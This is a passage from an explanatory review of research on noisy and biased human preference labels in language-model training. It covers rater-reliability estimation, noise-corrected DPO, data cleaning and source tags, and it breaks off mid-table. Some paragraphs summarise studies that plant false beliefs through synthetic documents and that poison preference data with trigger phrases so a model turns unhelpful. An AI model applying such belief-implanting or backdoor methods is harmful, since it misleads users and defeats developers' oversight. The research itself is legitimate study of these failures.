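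Filtering can also discard most of the data. In one test, the researchers set a threshold meant to keep errors below 10%, and only 16% of the examples passed it. The network also did poorly when they moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. None of the tests used preference pairs. The method could in principle screen an AI judge whose internal states are accessible, but researchers have no comparable way to read a human rater's.

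### Choosing supervisors by the errors a student inherits

A less accurate source of labels can be the better choice if its mistakes are random. A rater who makes random mistakes on 20% of pairs may teach a reward model better than one who is wrong on only 10% but always in favour of flattery, because only the random mistakes average out.

Li and Cai (2026) work out the general principle in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They assume that the student is linear, that training minimizes squared error, and that every supervisor would teach the same student. In the simplest case, a supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it filters out. The student's final error is the inherited part plus a fixed amount for whatever it could not learn even from correct labels. If that fixed amount is 1, two supervisors might compare like this:

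| | Inherited error | Filtered error | Supervisor's total error | Student's final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Supervisor 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Supervisor 2 is far more accurate, but Supervisor 1 produces the better student. Supervisor 2's student even does worse than Supervisor 2.

A developer usually cannot tell these cases apart by looking at the supervisors' labels, however many there are. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the correct labels differ but two supervisors' labels stay the same. The best mixture gives the first supervisor 5/8 of the weight in one situation and 3/8 in the other. Without any correct labels, no method of judging whether the student will improve on its supervisor can do better than a coin toss in both situations.

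The number of correct labels needed to choose a mixture depends on the number of supervisors, not the size of the student. With three supervisors and labels of +1 or −1, 200 correct labels are enough to keep the expected extra squared error from a poor choice of weights at or below 0.01, provided the developer also has plenty of unlabelled examples.

All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, and training a large language model on preference pairs breaks both of their main assumptions, so their exact figures won't carry over. The advice to judge a source by the student model trained on it is easier to transfer, because a developer can train a reward model on each source and compare the models on a small set of carefully checked labels.

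## Can training correct for unreliable raters?

A developer can learn how accurate each rater is from how often the raters agree with one another, even without any checked labels. This requires a record of which rater made each judgment. A rater's identity is the simplest provenance label, and statisticians worked out how to use it long before language models existed.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

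In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied patient records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when the true answer is unavailable.

When raters' accuracy is known, their votes can be weighted by it. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses answer A, two raters who are right 60% of the time choose B, and all three err independently. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of A, although a majority vote would pick B. At least six of the weaker raters would have to choose B to outweigh the stronger one.

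A rater who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right, while a rater who is right half the time provides no information. For example, if a rater is right only 10% of the time, her vote for B is evidence for A at odds of 9 to 1.

When nobody knows the accuracies, the method estimates them and the answers in turn:

1. Guess the better answer in each pair, at first by majority vote.
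2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often she matches these guesses.
3. Use the accuracies to recalculate the probability that each answer is better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

With the same three raters and a very large number of pairs, the majority vote makes the strong rater look 82% accurate and the others 76%. These figures imply that the strong rater has a 31% chance of being right when the other two disagree with her. The next round raises this estimate to 41%, and the sixth raises it above 50%. Further rounds bring it slowly towards the correct 80%, consistent with Dawid and Skene's description of the procedure as "slow but sure".

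The information comes from how often the raters agree with one another. The strong rater agrees with each weak rater on 58% of pairs, while the two weak raters agree with each other on only 52%.

### When the majority is wrong

Three raters who were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time would produce the same pattern. No number of votes alone can rule this out. Starting from a majority vote resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the majority is usually right.

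Suppose instead that the raters judge only pairs in which one answer flatters the user. One rater is right 90% of the time, and the other two like flattery and are right only 10% of the time. If the first picks the accurate answer and the others pick the flattering one, the true odds are 729 to 1 for the accurate answer, because a vote from a rater who is usually wrong is evidence for the other answer. The method starts from the majority vote, so it would get every rater's accuracy backwards and put the odds at 729 to 1 for the flattering answer.

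Mixing in ordinary pairs does not solve this. Three raters might each judge 90% of pairs correctly and err only on the rest, where flattery misleads all of them. They would then agree on every pair. Because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, it would estimate that all three are always right.

### Rater reliability in preference training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to preference pairs. Their version allows ties and estimates how often each rater gives each verdict when the true verdict is A, B or a tie. It can therefore detect a rater who avoids difficult choices by marking ties. They removed pairs whose most probable verdict was a tie, and gave the remaining pairs more weight in DPO when reliable raters agreed.

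One of their datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs judged by 227 raters. The table shows how often answers from Llama-3-8B, after training on MultiPref, beat those from a GPT-4 model on two tests. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all raters' votes count equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| With weights for agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
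| With estimated verdicts only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| With both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated verdicts, but not necessarily from knowing which raters to trust. The new verdicts included more ties, 29% instead of 12%, so the method also discarded many doubtful pairs. When Huang and colleagues simply removed the pairs with the lowest rater-reported confidence, the Arena-Hard score rose to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as the full method's.

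The reliability scores need cautious interpretation. They averaged 0.65 on MultiPref, where guessing would give about 0.33, but most of the raters with very low scores had judged only a few pairs. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the judgements listed third, for example, as one rater's. Results improved there too, but each such "rater" may be many people, so the improvement provides little evidence about individual reliability.

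Even correctly identifying each rater may not be enough. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that datasets usually record nothing about the state a rater was in. A rater who is careful in the morning and careless at night would get a single accuracy estimate that is wrong for both times of day.

Knowing who gave each score can also help correct for differences in how raters use a scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 raters in PRISM to convert a reward model's score into the score from 0 to 100 that the rater would give. The method pulls each line towards the average rater's, more strongly for raters who have given few scores, to limit the effect of sparse data. The typical error in predicting new scores fell from 25.5 points to 23.3.

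The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%. It could hardly have changed, because a rising line never reverses the order of two answers, and only one rater's line sloped downwards, slightly. People who consistently preferred answers the reward model scored low therefore seem to have been very rare in this dataset. Demographic labels would have been a poor substitute for rater identities. Of six traits, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically clear link to the fitted lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in where the lines started.

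### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If a developer doesn't know who gave each label but does know how often labels are wrong, the training loss can take this into account. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived such a correction for ordinary classification. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted it to preference pairs and called the result rDPO. With a flip rate of e, the corrected loss is

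$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{given label}) - e\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2e}$$

where L is the usual penalty. The formula subtracts what the wrong labels are expected to contribute. Take a reward model that gives the better answer an 86% chance of winning. The usual penalty is 0.15 if the label is right and 1.95 if it is wrong. With e at 0.2, the corrected penalties are −0.45 and 2.55. Since 80% of labels are right, the average is 0.8 × (−0.45) + 0.2 × 2.55, or 0.15, exactly the penalty that a clean label would have given.

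This correction removes the shrinkage that random flips cause in the gap between two scores, but it becomes unstable as e approaches 0.5, where the formula divides by zero. At 0.45, it multiplies the two penalties by 5.5 and −4.5, and at 0.49 by 25.5 and −24.5. The average is still right, but it now depends on large numbers cancelling out. The number of examples needed again grows with 1/(1−2e)², so a flip rate of 0.45 requires about 100 times as many as clean data. Small mistakes in estimating e also matter more. Using 0.48 instead of 0.45 shrinks the divisor, 1−2e, from 0.10 to 0.04.

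Memorization is another danger, because the corrected loss has no lower limit. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the correction adds a push of e/(1−2e) towards every given label, right or wrong, where e is the flip rate. This push doesn't fade once the model fits the label. At a flip rate of 0.4 it equals 2, twice the strongest push that ordinary DPO can apply. A model that can memorize each pair can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of every label, including the wrong ones.

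In their cleanest test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and randomly reversed 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier, which had also supplied the correct labels, scored the results:

| Training | Average score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO, 40% flipped | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO, 40% flipped | 0.83 |
| rDPO, 40% flipped | 0.99 |

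Conservative DPO adds the penalty for the reversed label instead of subtracting it. This makes the model more cautious but does not correct for flipped labels.

The experiment flips labels independently at a single rate, exactly as the theory assumes. Real errors rarely follow this pattern, and rDPO barely helped when Fu and colleagues planted errors alongside a marker phrase. Natarajan and colleagues allow different rates for the two kinds of wrong label, which helps when, for example, users often forget to "like" a good answer but rarely like a bad one. But they still assume that every good answer is equally likely to miss a like.

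### A small set of trusted labels

Unlike votes, checked labels provide a standard that doesn't depend on the raters. *CleanRM* uses them to estimate a separate pair of flip rates for each example. It trains a small network to predict these rates from the text, then uses the rates to reconstruct the correct labels. It adjusts the network until the reconstructed labels match the checked labels on similar texts as closely as possible. The corrected loss then uses the estimated rates for each example.

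The tests used three datasets, with 5% of the training labels set aside as trusted and the rest corrupted artificially. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
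| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| *CleanRM* | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a rate for each example worked clearly better than assuming a single rate. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model also made language models safer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 on HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 0.665 when the reward model had no correction.

The experiment provides limited evidence about preference pairs for two reasons. Its labels marked single answers as good or bad, and the paper leaves pairs to future work. The artificial errors also depended on another reward model's predictions, so a network could learn from the text where errors were likely. Accidental errors, such as a distracted rater clicking the wrong button, can't be predicted from the text in this way.

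Trusted labels could in principle expose flattery, since they would contradict the raters wherever raters had chosen a flattering response over a better one. But they would have to include enough such cases, and the people who provided them would have to be free of the same bias. In these tests, the "trusted" labels were the datasets' original labels, including their mistakes.

### Removing or flipping suspect pairs

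A simpler approach is to clean the dataset before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. Some methods ask a language model to recheck each label, some use reward models, and others select pairs by features such as prompt complexity. Several have two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that reverses their labels.

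The table shows average scores from a separate reward model for Llama3-8B's answers after DPO. The committee consists of six public reward models.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of the committee disagrees: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
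| Most of the committee disagrees: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All of the committee disagrees: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All of the committee disagrees: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removing pairs that most of the committee opposed gave the best score on all four datasets. Flipping their labels usually did worse because it only repairs pairs in which the rater picked the wrong answer. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the committee flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Reversing the label on such a pair cannot make it useful, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

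The case for flipping labels is stronger when the models unanimously disagree with them. On HH-RLHF, flipping beat removal for pairs whose labels all six models opposed. Yeh and colleagues, who had used a committee of eight to study the same dataset, based a cleaning method on this distinction. They flipped labels that all eight opposed, removed harmlessness pairs with low agreement, where both answers were often bad, and kept other disputed pairs as matters of taste. GPT-4o judged the resulting model at least as good as the original on 77% of prompts. They also report that accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the data, and cleaning also makes a test easier.

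The benchmark's results seem less stable than its conclusions suggest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models opposed nearly halved the score, yet removing those same pairs along with many others raised it by a third. Better labels are unlikely to explain both changes, so much of the difference may come from chance variation between training runs. The evaluation is also somewhat circular because it uses one reward model to judge data that other reward models have cleaned. If they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, cleaning can strengthen that bias and still raise the score. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without correct labels they cannot tell how many errors each method caught or how many good labels it discarded.

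### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

The methods so far try to make unreliable comparisons safe to train on. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) instead uses comparisons to help replace faulty demonstrations, the sample answers that a model imitates before preference training. Demonstrations will contain mistakes too if people wrote them in a hurry.

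In each round, the researchers first split the demonstrations into halves and train one model on each half. Each model then writes new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it can't simply repeat the errors it was trained on. A rater compares each new answer with the existing demonstration, and the preferred one stays in the dataset. At most 15% of the demonstrations change in a round. Finally, the researchers train a fresh model on the revised set.

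Ye and colleagues tested this on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, using small models to supply both the demonstrations and the comparisons for larger ones. DPO on the unreliable comparisons improved the larger models little or not at all. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, they learned the errors in the comparisons, while a strong penalty kept them from unlearning the errors in the demonstrations. Label refinement avoids this problem because a bad comparison affects only one demonstration and the next model is trained afresh. It outperformed DPO in all four combinations of task and model. The comparisons were still necessary, since replacing demonstrations without using a rater made the models worse.

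The researchers also hired people to write 1,000 demonstrations, with a minute or two for each, and to compare answers in under a minute. One participant explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and a rater replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Refinement again beat DPO over two rounds. The results suggested that people's comparisons were fairly reliable despite the time limit, so this part of the study was only a mild test of training with unreliable raters. None of the experiments included RLHF with a separate reward model.

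Refinement works if raters choose the better answer more than half the time. If raters prefer flattery, refinement would replace honest demonstrations with flattering ones.

### Error or a minority's preference?

All of these corrections need some idea of the right answer, and most take it from agreement among raters. They can therefore treat a minority's taste as an error. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer long, sympathetic answers and three prefer short ones, with equal consistency. Dawid and Skene's method would rate the three as almost always wrong and count each of their votes for a short answer as evidence for the long one. Huang and colleagues write that their estimated preference is not meant to impose a single correct answer, but training still uses it to decide which answer to reward.

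Ghafouri and colleagues used repeated judgements to look for stable opinions. The same method can help to tell slips from preferences, because a rater who judges the same pair again will repeat a settled preference but usually not a slip. A model that scores answers separately for each rater or group could then keep a rater's preference for short answers instead of averaging it away.

But a firmly held misconception will also remain. If three physicians reject antibiotics for a cold and seven laypeople outvote them, the votes look the same as when three people who like short answers are outvoted by seven who like long ones. Giving each group its own scores would preserve the physicians' judgement, but the reward model would still favour answers that recommend antibiotics for everyone else. Modelling raters therefore separates error from preference only when evidence other than the votes can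 settle the comparison. No such evidence can settle how long an answer should be, so the developer has to decide whose preference the model should follow.

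## Do models learn less from sources marked as unreliable?

Dawid and Skene's method estimates each rater's accuracy and corrects the labels before anyone trains a model on them. Developers could instead leave wrong judgements in place, label each example with its source, and rely on the model to learn less from unreliable sources.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when two claims in a prompt conflict, models tend to favour the one from the more credible source. After training, however, a model can no longer see the training examples or their labels when it answers a user, so a label can only help if it has already changed how much the model learned from the example. Two detailed experiments tested this with facts instead of preference pairs, and their results suggest different answers.

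### Two random tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used labels with no prior meaning, so any effect had to come from the training data. They took 4,000 famous people and gave most of them an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Some training texts, called definitions, linked an alias to a person. Others used the alias in a question about the person, such as when they were born or what they did, and gave the answer. There were six questions per person. A definition never appeared in the same text as questions about its alias, so it could help the model answer them only if the model had learned it.

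Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. Training ran in two stages:

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| Stage 1, questions and answers | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
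| Stage 2, definition | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Stage 2, questions and answers | None | None |
| Test | Do answers about bgn fit Darwin? | Do answers about qwe fit Curie? |

Stage 1 covered 1,000 people for each tag, and stage 2 introduced 320 new people for each. In stage 2, only the tags indicated which of the new definitions were useful. Using them could not improve the model's predictions of the stage 2 texts.

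The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment 20 times with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people. After stage 2, the model was better at answering questions about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The gap was wider when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Stage 1 had changed how the model learned in stage 2, although they used ordinary training that wasn't designed to cause this.

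They describe the differences as small but significant. The model also predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it had memorized the unreliable ones too but used them less in its answers. The equivalent for preference data would be a model that memorizes wrong labels without adopting the preferences they express.

Even in stage 1, where the answers contradicted every unreliable definition, some of the false information still affected the model's answers. The model did slightly worse on people with an unreliable definition than on people with no definition.

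### When the tags make a difference

Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the experiment to see what the effect depends on:

| What they changed | What happened to the gap between the tags |
|---|---|
| Reliability of the tags | Widened as the tags became more reliable, and disappeared when they carried no information |
| Size of the model | First became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and grew in larger models |
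| Word order in the definitions | Appeared clearly only when the person's name came last |
| Batch size, the number of texts behind each training step | Shrank with larger batches, and practically disappeared when one batch held nearly the whole dataset |

The word-order result fits a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B". At test time the model had to recall the person from the alias, which it could do only if the training data gave them in that order. Model size matters partly because the model must already have learned facts about the people. If it has not learned that Socrates lived in Greece, an answer that places "abc" in the UK gives it no evidence that the definition is false.

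When the tags were right 95% of the time, they outweighed the evidence about individual people. The model learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in stage 1 showed which definitions were true. If preference training worked the same way, a physician's occasional mistake could influence a model more than a general rater's correct judgement.

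The effect also appeared with questions about films and books, in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, and in an image classifier. A small model trained from scratch on lists of numbers showed a weak effect. The evidence from T5, a model with a different architecture, is less convincing than the paper's main text suggests, because accuracy was falling during training on one dataset and the two-stage version showed no effect on the other.

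### Why a tag might change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two main explanations, which are compatible. The gradient-alignment hypothesis concerns the training updates. For every text, training computes a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to predict that text better. After a small step of size η on a definition, the penalty on a related question changes by approximately

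$$-\eta \; g_{\text{definition}} \cdot g_{\text{question}}$$

where the two *g*'s are the gradients for the definition and the question. If they point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorize the definition with hardly any effect on the answer.

The researchers measured these gradients after stage 1, before the model had seen any stage 2 definitions. The gradients of the new definitions were more similar to those of the matching questions when the definitions had the reliable tag. Earlier research suggests that training in small batches favours parameters for which the gradients of different batches agree, and that larger batches weaken this tendency. Larger batches did weaken the tag effect, but they also made the model worse at everything else, so the cause is unclear. The gradient similarity is almost the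 same finding as the tag effect, because a definition can improve an answer only if their gradients partly align. It doesn't explain why stage 1 aligned the gradients more for one tag than for the other.

According to the selective-retrieval hypothesis, the difference arises when the model answers a question. The model might store definitions with different tags in different places and learn in stage 1 to retrieve from only one of those places. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to identify which tag an alias's definition had carried, using the model's internal activations as it processed a question about that alias.

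The probe failed with the standard order of tag, alias and name, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The tags affected learning in both cases, so the model probably does not retrieve a definition's tag to determine whether to use the definition. A refined version of the hypothesis is still possible, in which the model can retrieve only what it stored under the reliable tag and gets noise for everything else.

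The model may also have learned to read the tags as something like "is" and "is not". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly suggests that the model infers how reliable a source is because that would explain the training data. To see what happens when the tags have these meanings from the start, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped stage 1 and replaced the random tags with the English words "is" and "is not". The model learned names better from the "is" statements, but there was no difference on questions about the person's life, such as where they had lived.

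The researchers also used a third random tag, which appeared only in stage 2. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. When they combined both stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. The two-stage result suggests that the gap between the original tags might arise because the model learns less from the unreliable source, with no added benefit from marking the other one as reliable.

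### Named sources and marks of useful data

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a much larger effect with two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave contradictory descriptions of the same 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source, each matching one outlet's version. The researchers then asked GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) to describe the other 20.

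| Unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Test answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

This task was easier than the one with aliases, because the model only had to repeat a description. It could succeed by learning that text without a source usually copies TechNews. Berglund and colleagues also asked the model to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, but their early results were inconclusive.

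Labels can also help models learn more from useful data when nothing in the dataset is false. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk data about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or never. The junk data cut how much the models learned about the useful eighth by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, and eliminated it when each person in those biographies appeared 300 times.

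Nobody told the models what the token meant. Learning the marked biographies helped because the same people came up again, whereas facts about the others almost never did. The result shows that a model can discover which source is worth learning from, but the test was whether the source's facts were repeated, not whether they were true. A popular misconception would easily pass the same test because it is repeated often.

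### Warnings in plain English

The models in these experiments learned what the tags meant during training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined labels that already had a meaning before training, such as the name of a respected institution or a statement that a document is false. The paper mainly studied how deeply a model can absorb a false claim.

For each claim, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which is 25 times as large as Pythia-2.8B, on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022, to egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A subtler technical falsehood was that Roman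 concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief by checking whether the model's answers fitted the false claim, including in tasks that never mentioned it. For example, a model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F might use that temperature when writing software for an oven. Models also held to most of the claims in a debate with another model that argued against them, so they had learned much more than to repeat sentences from the training data.

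They then changed the labels and other signs of reliability:

| Change to the training data | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| Documents cite real experts and institutions, invented ones, or none | No strong effect |
| Documents use everyday language instead of technical terms | Somewhat lower on some tests |
| Documents open with a warning that they are false | Lower only for egregious claims |
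| Documents open with a longer warning that says which parts are false | Lower only for egregious claims |
| Chats contain a warning in the user's message or the assistant's reply | Lower only for egregious claims |
| Documents open with an instruction to pretend | None for egregious claims, partly lower for others |
| Chats open with an instruction to pretend | None for any kind of claim |

The result for experts and institutions is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have already learned from the web whom to trust. Slocum and colleagues had another model edit the documents and change as little else as possible, so this comparison is fairly clean. The comparison for everyday language is less clean, because the edits often made the documents more generic and the belief fell most on a test that itself used technical language. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated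 the claim clearly mattered more than any sign of credibility.

One warning stated outright that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, and another attributed it to an imaginary country called Makebelievistan. When researchers showed the models such documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily identified the warning and said no. But training on the same documents still changed the models' answers. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated most of the documents as highly synthetic, so it could recognize a document as suspect and still learn its claim.

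A smaller study found much the same with program code. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on code with security flaws, either presented as correct or surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model wrote flawed code in 83.3% of tests after training on the code presented as correct and 76.7% after training on the code with warnings, compared with 16.7% before training. Training on prose that explained the flaws without showing any code raised the rate to only 33.3%.

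These rates are all consistent with as few as 30 test outputs per condition. With a sample that small, the study could easily miss a real reduction of 20 percentage points, so the paper's description of the results as "statistically indistinguishable" does not mean that warnings have no effect. The model trained on warnings also reproduced them in every output, because they were part of the text it had learned to write. Producing flawed code with a warning attached is still a bad habit, though better than presenting flawed code as sound.

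### How much could the warnings have reduced?

Slocum and colleagues may also have missed a partial effect of the warnings, because they repeated each claim so often. In a separate test without warnings, the model usually came to believe false claims after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. At 10,000, it already accepted the more plausible claims on most questions, while its belief in the egregious ones kept rising with more documents.

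If a warning made each document only a quarter as effective, 40,000 documents with warnings would have the same effect as 10,000 without them. Models would appear to learn plausible claims just as well but egregious ones less well, as the researchers observed. The results therefore show that a warning doesn't stop a model from learning a claim repeated in 40,000 documents, but the model may still learn less from each document that carries one. A test with 2,000 documents would give better evidence of whether it does.

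Another possible reason that only the egregious claims were affected is that they contradicted what the model had already learned. A warning that gravity does not follow an inverse cube law agrees with the physics it learned, but the model has no such knowledge to support a warning about a golfer's career decisions. If warnings work mainly by drawing on what the model has already learned, they will help least with errors that it has no other way to recognize.

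### Why pretending worked

The only label that fully prevented the model from believing the false facts was a system prompt in the training chats, which is text placed before the user's first message. The prompt listed the facts, described them as false and instructed the model to pretend they were true, and the assistant's replies did so. When the researchers removed the system prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer gave the false answers.

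Slocum and colleagues suggest that, because of the instruction, training changed how the model role-plays but not how it normally answers. Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to training prompts, relies on a similar idea.

The system prompt also contained the false facts, so the model could predict the assistant's replies by reading the prompt and had less need to store the facts in its parameters. But the longer warnings on the documents also summarized the false claims and did not prevent belief, so having the information in view is not always enough to prevent it. A chat experiment in which the system prompt stated the facts without asking the model to pretend would separate the two explanations, but Slocum and colleagues do not report one.

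The format also mattered. When the same instruction was at the top of documents, the model still learned the plausible claims to some extent. A chat model has learned from many examples that a system prompt governs the replies below it. Web pages rarely begin with an instruction that changes how to read the rest, so the model was less likely to apply a line at the top of a document to the text below it.

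### Learned tags against stated warnings

The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' study changed what a model learned, but most of the warnings in Slocum and colleagues' study did so only for egregious claims. Model size doesn't easily explain the difference, because the effect of the tags grew with size, yet the warnings failed in a much larger model.

A more likely reason is that stage 1 rewarded the model for distinguishing between the tags. For 1,000 people per tag, using definitions with the reliable tag helped it predict the answers, while using those with the unreliable tag made its predictions worse. The model then continued to treat the tags differently when it saw new definitions in stage 2. The training with warnings had no stage like this. Each warning was followed by the same false claim, which the model had to predict, and nothing else in the training data showed that the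 claim was wrong, so learning to discount documents with warnings would not have improved the model's predictions.

*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) shows that the wording of a label can matter far less than what training rewards. Jia and Wu trained models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always stood beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. The nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well as "Reward". In one version, the training prompts told the model to ignore the note, but the note still always marked the correct option, and the model followed it in more than 99% of tests.

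Rewards don't explain all of these results, however. The model disbelieved the claims it was pretending to accept, though training never rewarded it for disbelieving them. The "is" and "is not" statements had a partial effect, even though they came with no questions that made the distinction useful. A label's meaning can influence learning when earlier training has already tied that meaning to a different way of responding.

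The two experiments also measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared two tags and found that the model learned less from one of them. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model still believed the claim at the end of training. If a source label halved what a model learns from each example, the first experiment would show an effect, but the model could still end up believing an error that recurs thousands of times. An error that raters share, such as a preference for flattery, would recur in this way.

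A direct comparison would include a stage 1 for warnings, in which developers train a model on documents whose warnings prove correct, alongside questions with the true answers. They would then add new false claims with the same warnings, keeping the training data and the number of repetitions matched across the experiments. Without this comparison, the failure of Slocum and colleagues' warnings is weak evidence about warnings that a model has learned to use. Slocum and colleagues also tested only a few of the possible designs.

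### From facts to preference pairs

Jia and Wu also ran a small test with preference pairs, which neither of the two main experiments used. They trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, using the correct letter as the chosen answer and a wrong letter as the rejected one. The "(Reward: 5)" note again marked the correct option.

| β, the resistance to drift | Marked wrong option scored highest | Same option scored highest without any notes |
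|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 14% |

A third setting, with β at 0.5, gave no usable result because the model scored option A highest on every question. The test measured the scores of single letters rather than finished answers, but it does show that preference training can tie a label to the winning answer, much as Fu and colleagues' models had tied unhelpfulness to the year in the prompt. However, the note was still visible when Jia and Wu tested the model, so they measured whether a model follows a label it can see, not whether it learns less from a labelled example.

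To reproduce the tag experiment with preference pairs, developers would need a substitute for its questions and answers. Suppose general raters judge answers about colds and blood pressure, with a provenance label on each judgement, and physicians judge the answers about colds too, without labels. Where the two groups disagree, the reward model can fit the physicians' judgements only if it keeps the general raters' choices from affecting the scores it gives when there is no label. If it learned to do that for colds, it might also carry over less of the general raters' preference for flattery when scoring unlabelled answers about blood pressure.

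Real raters would give a model a much weaker signal of reliability than the tags did. In the main tag experiment, one source was always right and the other always wrong. Even when Krasheninnikov et al. and Berglund et al. made the sources less consistent, the worse one was wrong at least half the time, which raters seldom are. If physicians judge 95% of pairs correctly and general raters 85%, a model that learned less from all the general raters' labels would mostly be discounting correct ones.

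It would also not show when their mistakes occur, which may be only when one answer flatters the user. The model would have to use both the label and the content of the answers to learn when to discount the judgement, whereas the right way to treat each random tag was the same every time.

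## Can quality labels let a model use poor data without copying it?

Tags and warnings can at best make a model learn less from a bad source. Conditional training instead has the model learn from both good and bad examples, each labeled by quality. Training fits p(answer | prompt, label), the probability of an answer given the prompt and the label. When the model is used, the developer always supplies the label for good answers.

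### Three ways to use the same mixed data

Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers to people who ask whether to take antibiotics for a cold. In 400 of them the advice is correct, and the developer has labelled these "good". The other 600 recommend antibiotics and carry the label "poor". If the model fits its training data perfectly, the three options lead to these results:

| Training | Answers used | Correct answers from the trained model |
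|---|---|---|
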